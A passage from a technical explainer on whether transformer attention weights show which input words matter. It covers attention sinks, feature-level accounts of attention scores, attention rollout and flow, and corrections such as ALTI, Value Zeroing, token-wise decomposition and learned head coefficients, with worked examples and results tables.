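Removing the whole state at the first position without retraining makes performance collapse, although the word there can't be essential to most questions. The model evidently depends on having a fixed place for surplus attention weight. With a key of zero, the first position would score 0 for every query, and more of the weight would fall on positions with real content. Much of the collapse comes from a disturbance the model had never encountered, since fine-tuning recovers most of the lost performance. Partial masking improves performance by half a point at most.

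Shi and colleagues argue that the massive activation causes the attention sink, but their heatmaps already show a sink at layer 7, where attention runs before the feed-forward network that produces the massive activation. They say the state's direction is already fixed by then. If so, the state's direction, rather than its size, may attract the attention weight.

Draye and colleagues fine-tuned models for sparse attention by multiplying each attention weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1, without rescaling the remaining weights, so a head can ignore every position. In ordinary GPT-2, the share of attention on the start marker grows after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse version, attention on the start marker is mostly confined to the first three layers and is about zero from layer 5 on, while prediction error rises only from 3.48 to 3.50. This fits the idea that heads put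 attention on sinks when they have nothing to take from other positions, and no longer need to once they can switch themselves off.

### Explaining a weight by features

If the word at a position doesn't explain its weight, the contents of its key might. A growing line of research describes hidden states as combinations of features, which are directions that become active on a recognizable kind of text, such as words for large quantities. Suppose feature a has direction u_a and strength f_a(i) at position i. Ignoring normalization, the attention score then splits into pairs of features:

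s_ij ≈ Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (W_Q u_a) · (W_K u_b).

Each term gives the joint contribution of feature a at the receiving position and feature b at the attended position j. The features at j may have come from other words, so this kind of explanation doesn't assume that a position stands for its own token.

Draye and colleagues applied the idea to their sparse GPT-2 with the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which the model should continue with "small". They used a cross-layer transcoder to find features. This is an auxiliary network that approximates the feed-forward layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features they found fell into four main groups, related to opposition, size, quoted text and the output "small".

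They then asked how the size features at "large" affect the output. Five attention connections from the last position to "large", each in a different head, carry 80% of that effect. In ordinary GPT-2, reaching 80% takes more than forty heads. For each of the five, the researchers traced which features shaped the query and which shaped the key:

- The query at the last position, an opening quotation mark, depends mainly on features for quoted text.
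- The key at "large" depends on features for size and on features for opposition. In one head, three of the five strongest features respond to size or quantity at "large" itself. The other two respond to comparison and contrast and come from an earlier position.
- The value and output matrices turn the representation of "large" into one that favours "small".

A heatmap of these heads would be dark at "large", where the content comes from. It would not show that "opposite" helped attract the weight, just as the heatmap of an induction head doesn't show the first "Vernon". It also would not show that the heads pass on something closer to "small" than to "large". Draye and colleagues report that the result agrees with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of a similar prompt in *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions* (2025).

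The explanation depends on the quality of the features and their labels. One feature in the opposition group is active on the word "wider" in every example shown, as in "the wider region", so it may represent comparison rather than opposition. The calculation also holds the model's nonlinear steps fixed and omits the less influential features, leaving 82 of the 459 features active on this prompt in the final graph.

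Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, and Draye and colleagues trained them only for GPT-2, not for the larger OLMo-7B. The sparse model also works only partly like the original. On two other tasks, the sparse and ordinary versions of GPT-2 shared 40% to 50% of their most important heads. For individual connections, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads.

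## Tracing attention back to the input words

Attention weights can still be useful despite mixing, because researchers can try to measure the mixing and correct for it. In the linear example with "the awful film", the attention weights and the matrix M together gave each word's true share. In a transformer, attention in earlier layers does much of the mixing, so the attention weights from those layers give a first estimate of M.

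### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, turned this idea into a method called attention rollout. Let W_l be the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the heads, with one row for each receiving position. The skip connection adds the vector already at a position to whatever attention brings in. To allow for this, Abnar and Zuidema average the weights with the identity matrix I, which stands for a position keeping its own vector:

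A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I.

They then multiply the results across layers:

R = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1.

Row i of R estimates how much each input token contributes to the hidden state at position i after layer L. The multiplication sums over every path from an input token to that state.

Take a text of two words and a model with two layers:

| Receiving position | Attention weights | Averaged with the identity |
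|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Layer 1, second | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.20, 0.80 |
| Layer 2, first | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.95 |

For the second position, the share of the first word is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.22, which leaves 0.78 for the second word. For the first position, the shares are 0.50 and 0.50. The second position therefore depends on the first word more than you would expect from its layer 2 weight of 0.1. Of the 0.22, 0.19 reached the second position in layer 1 and stayed at that position through layer 2.

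Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the numbers in the last column as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each word to each position. In the example, the second position could receive 0.25 from the first word and 0.85 from the second. These maximums don't have to sum to 1.

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The model makes its prediction from a marker added to the sentence. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" symbol, recorded the effect on the predicted probability, and calculated the rank correlation between these effects and the marker's attention scores. These are averages over 2,000 sentences:

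| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention weights do well only in layer 1, where they apply to embeddings that haven't been mixed yet. In the upper layers, tracing the weights back to the input greatly improves the correlation.

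Part of that improvement, rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71, may simply reverse an earlier drop. In layer 1, averaging with the identity halves the marker's weights on all the other tokens and raises its weight on itself. The other tokens stay in the same order, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must come entirely from the marker's own place in the ranking. The marker's share of itself shrinks with depth, which may undo the drop.

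The advantage was also much smaller in DistilBERT, a model that other researchers had pre-trained. Abnar and Zuidema compared its last-layer scores with gradients on 100 sentences from film reviews. The correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout would be correct if each layer averaged the vectors in the proportions given by A. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies the method to transformers that predict a number, and explicitly treats it as a description of the movement that attention produces, not as an exact account of the hidden states.

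One unrealistic assumption is that attention and the skip connection always contribute equally. In the two-word example, the first word's share at the second position is 0.22 under this assumption. With the same attention weights, it would be 0.38 without a skip connection and about 0.10 if attention supplied only a fifth of each layer's output.

Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks and the lengths of the vectors that attention adds up, and it assumes that a head copies everything in a hidden state evenly. Suppose a two-layer model consists of just the two heads that completed "Vernon Dursley said that Vernon", and the first-layer head puts all its weight on the previous word. Rollout then gives "Dursley" and the first "Vernon" about 0.24 each at the last position. Both words do matter, but these scores depend on the assumption that the induction head copied both, when it copies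 only "Dursley".

In a model that generates text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so rollout favours the start of the text. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. With three words and equal attention to all available positions in every layer, rollout for the last position after three layers gives 0.45 to the first word, 0.25 to the second and 0.30 to the third. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this restriction and warned that anyone using their methods on other models should first correct for it.

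*AtMan* (2023) reports poor results for rollout in generative models. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, an adapted version of rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which works by disturbing the model's attention. On images, the adapted rollout put most of the attention on the last two patches, possibly because of the restriction on which positions the model can use.

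Finally, rollout gives the same scores whichever answer the model gives, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. In a mixed film review, "superb" and "boring" could get equal scores even though they push the decision in opposite directions.

### Vector lengths

The simplest repair is to take account of how long the vectors are. A head adds up terms of the form α_ij f(h_j), where f stands for multiplication by the value and output matrices. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* replaces the weight α_ij with the length of the whole term,

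‖α_ij f(h_j)‖.

If contribution is measured by the length of the weighted vector, a weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 4.

In BERT, accounting for vector length matters most for special markers and punctuation. The rank correlation between a position's attention weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for the separator between passages and −0.25 for commas and full stops. At these positions, heads thus tend to put large weights on short vectors, which contribute little to the output. For all other tokens except the classification marker, the correlation was −0.06, so large weights on ordinary words don't systematically fall on short vectors. However, rare words have longer vectors than common ones, which the weights alone don't show.

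The same paper tests the method on word alignment in German-to-English translation. For each English word, the test checks whether the source position with the largest weight, or the longest weighted vector, matches an alignment made by people. These are the error rates for the best layer, averaged over five trained models:

| English word matched to the attention | By weight | By vector length |
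|---|---|---|
| The word the model is about to write | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word it has just written | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Using vector lengths helps, but matching the attention to the right English word helps much more. When the model has just written "a" and is about to write "student", the early layers attend to the German word for "a". A heatmap that labels those weights "student" is off by one word, even if every hidden state represents its own token perfectly.

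The error of 25.0 is slightly lower than the 28.4 of fast-align, the alignment program Koehn and Knowles used as their standard. Picking the best layer didn't require human alignments, because the best layer was also the one with the longest weighted vectors on average.

These results favour reading positions as words. The attention in this test is over hidden states that have passed through the entire encoder, yet the position with the longest weighted vector usually holds the right source word. But agreement with human alignments doesn't show that this reading is faithful to the model, since a model could translate a word correctly by drawing on other positions.

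### The skip connection

Kobayashi and colleagues then extended the calculation to the skip connection and the normalization step, and found the low mixing ratios described earlier for BERT. If attention and the skip connection contributed equally, as rollout assumes, an average of 48.6% of an attention block's output in BERT-base would come from other positions. The measured average is 18.8%, with values ranging from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers, so replacing rollout's 0.5 with a better constant wouldn't fix it.

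Part of the reason is that the value and output matrices shrink the vectors that pass through them. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that the matrices multiply the length of a typical vector by 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. In the much smaller BERT-tiny, the factor is 1.86, and the mixing ratio is also higher.

The skip connection is the main reason a position in a transformer can still represent its word. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Yihe Dong and others that without it, the vectors at different positions rapidly become multiples of one another as layers are stacked. A weight on one position would then mean almost the same as a weight on any other.

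But the low mixing ratio also weakens the case for heatmaps, because if attention changes a hidden state only slightly, each attention weight matters only slightly. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why other researchers could replace the learned weights of many heads with equal weights and lose almost no performance.

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues point out that the vector carried by the skip connection already contains context from earlier layers. A ratio of 15% in layer 8 therefore shows that layer 8 mostly preserves the vector it receives, but not that this vector still represents the input word. Small losses add up over the layers, so the skip connection justifies treating a position as its input word mainly in the early layers.

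### ALTI

Ferrando and colleagues use the same breakdown of the attention block, in which the output y_i is a sum of vectors T_i(x_j), one from each position, plus a constant. They argue that length is a poor measure of contribution because it ignores direction. Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each vector is to the output:

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖ − ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖), divided by the total over all positions.

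The double bars here stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components, which avoids the problem with squaring mentioned earlier.

Suppose three positions supply the vectors (4, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, 0), which add up to (3, 3). Measured by ordinary length, their shares are 49%, 27% and 24%. ALTI gives them 50%, 50% and 0%, because the last vector points away from the output. The 0% is debatable, because ALTI measures how closely the output resembles each vector, and removing the last vector would still change the output to (5, 3).

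ALTI then multiplies the shares across layers, just as rollout does with its averaged weights. To test the result, Ferrando and colleagues deleted between 5% and 50% of the tokens from a text, starting with the highest scores, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop is better. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | SST | Yelp | IMDB | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
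| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

ALTI does best on every dataset, and on SST it also does best with RoBERTa and DistilBERT. In the reverse test, which keeps only the top-scoring tokens, it is again best or tied for best. It beats integrated gradients even though they take the predicted class into account and ALTI's scores are the same for every class.

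All the attention-based methods in the table combine layers by multiplication, so the differences come from how they score each layer. GlobEnc, by Modarressi and colleagues, scores each layer by vector lengths and includes the skip connection and both normalization steps. Replacing rollout's averaged weights with these lengths roughly doubles the drop on SST, and ALTI nearly doubles it again. So the earlier layers' attention weights alone are a poor estimate of mixing in BERT.

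### Value Zeroing

ALTI still omits the feed-forward network. Mohebbi and colleagues include it with a method they call Value Zeroing, which runs the whole layer again. To measure how much the hidden state at position i takes from position j, they set the value vector at j to zero in every head of the layer and leave the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights, unchanged. The score is the cosine distance between the new output at i and the original output.

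Value Zeroing was tested on sentences in which a single word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", BERT has to fill in "do" rather than "does" because "pictures" is plural. At every layer, Value Zeroing assigned more of its score to such words than the other measures of mixing did. Raw attention weights assigned less to them than random scores would.

Mohebbi and colleagues then combined each measure across layers by rollout, and correlated the results with the effect of replacing each input token with an "unknown" symbol:

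| Score for a single layer | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector lengths, with skip connection | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| The same, with normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Lengths that account for the skip connection and normalization describe the attention block more completely than lengths that don't, but they predict the importance of words less accurately. Mohebbi and colleagues think this is because the vector from the skip connection outweighs everything else in the calculation. Value Zeroing leaves this vector in place and measures only what each value adds.

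The best correlation is only 0.31, although noise among the unimportant words probably lowers all the rank correlations. Still, rollout is slightly worse than chance in BERT, whereas it reached 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model on a similar grammatical task with the same kind of test.

Mohebbi and colleagues use removal both to measure mixing and to judge the scores, which may favour their own method, Value Zeroing. ALTI and Value Zeroing each came first in the paper that introduced it. Both papers find that raw attention weights combined by rollout do badly, and this finding is more trustworthy than either paper's ranking of the better methods.

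### Splitting every hidden state by input token

The methods so far score one layer at a time and then multiply, which assumes that each layer passes on an even sample of what it receives. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, avoid this assumption by keeping the contributions of different tokens apart throughout the network. They write every hidden state in a text-generating model as a sum,

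h_i = Σ_k h_i,k + b_i,

where h_i,k is the part that comes from input token k, and b_i collects the model's constant terms. The calculation goes through the model in order:

1. At the input, the vector at each position consists entirely of its own token's part.
2. The normalization step divides every part by the same number, calculated from the full vector.
3. Attention moves the parts separately, using the model's actual weights. Token k's part at position i is the weighted sum of token k's parts at all available positions, plus what was already there.
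4. The feed-forward network isn't linear, so Oh and Schuler replace its activation function with the tangent line at the value the model computed. They apply the slope to each part and add the remainder to b_i.

After the last layer, the parts still add up exactly to the model's output scores. Subtracting token k's part from those scores gives a new probability for the next word, and the drop in that word's log probability measures token k's importance.

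The sum is exact, but a single token's importance may differ from the effect of deleting it. Suppose a unit in the feed-forward network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and gets 3 from one word and −2 from another. Its output of 1 splits exactly into 3 and −2, but without the first word it would output 0, not −2.

The decomposition also holds the attention weights fixed, so in "Vernon Dursley said that Vernon" it would give the first "Vernon" no credit for attracting the induction head's attention.

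Oh and Schuler applied the method to a version of the language model OPT with about 125 million parameters. Their importance scores correlated only weakly with each layer's average attention weights. The correlation was highest in layer 1, and they attribute its decline in higher layers to mixing. Mixing is a plausible explanation, but attention sinks could produce the same decline, since they too become more common after the first few layers.

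Gradients agreed with the importance scores somewhat better than attention did. Oh and Schuler point out that gradients shrink towards zero when the model is nearly certain of the next word, so they understate the importance of every token in those cases.

The scores look sensible in that the most important words were mainly ones that often occur with the predicted word, as "wedding" does with "groom". When the predicted word had already appeared in the text, its earlier occurrence also contributed substantially. But the most important word was often not the one a linguist would choose. For personal pronouns, it belonged to an earlier mention of the same person only 26.6% of the time, whereas choosing the most recent pronoun was right 36.8% of the time. It is hard to say whether the scores are wrong or the model really relies on those words, because Oh and Schuler compared the scores with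 other measures and with grammatical annotations, not with the effects of deleting words.

### Learning which heads track the input

Keeping a separate vector for every pair of positions takes a lot of computation, and Oh and Schuler chose a small model for that reason. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with models of up to 8 billion parameters and didn't trace information through the layers at all. As described earlier, they learn which heads have weights that predict the effect of deleting text. The score for a piece of text s is

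score(s) = Σ_h θ_h a_h(s),

where a_h(s) is the attention that head h pays to s while the model writes its answer, and θ_h is that head's learned coefficient. The sum covers all heads in all layers.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and made 32 versions of each, deleting each token with a probability of one half. They adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the model's probability of giving its original answer. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but has to be done only once. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half as long as running the model on it.

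They compared the method with others on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three question-answering datasets. In one test, they deleted the five top-scoring pieces and measured how much less likely the answer became. In another, they checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. The learned scores consistently did better than gradients. They also did well on Phi-3.5-mini, where attention averaged over all heads performed poorly.

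The coefficients seem to describe the model rather than a particular task. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences. The method also worked on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and identified the parts of the reasoning that the answer depended on.

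The scores can also help models answer questions. Each question in HotpotQA requires information from two passages, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the models' answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention did.

This is the best evidence so far that attention weights in large models contain reliable information about the input text. But it is weaker evidence about individual words, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete tokens by blocking attention to them in every layer and head. The model loses both the word and any information its position had collected from other positions. A large weight on a comma could correctly predict that deleting it has a large effect, even if the comma itself contributes nothing.

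### What the corrections add to the weights

When one of these methods succeeds, it shows that attention weights can help identify the important words, but it doesn't show that a heatmap of the raw weights displays them. Rollout needs the weights of all earlier layers. ALTI and Value Zeroing also need the layer's other components and the vectors that the weights multiply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues need thousands of deletions to determine which heads to use. In each case, the researchers also tested some form of uncorrected or averaged attention, and it usually did much worse.

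It isn't clear how much of the success is due to the attention weights, because ALTI's scores also depend on the value vectors and the skip connection. One could replace the learned weights with equal weights in ALTI's formula, leave the model itself unchanged, and repeat the deletion test. If the scores remained nearly as good, most of the information about important words would be in the vectors. The answer is clearer for the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, because attention weights are the only thing it takes from the model when scoring a new text.
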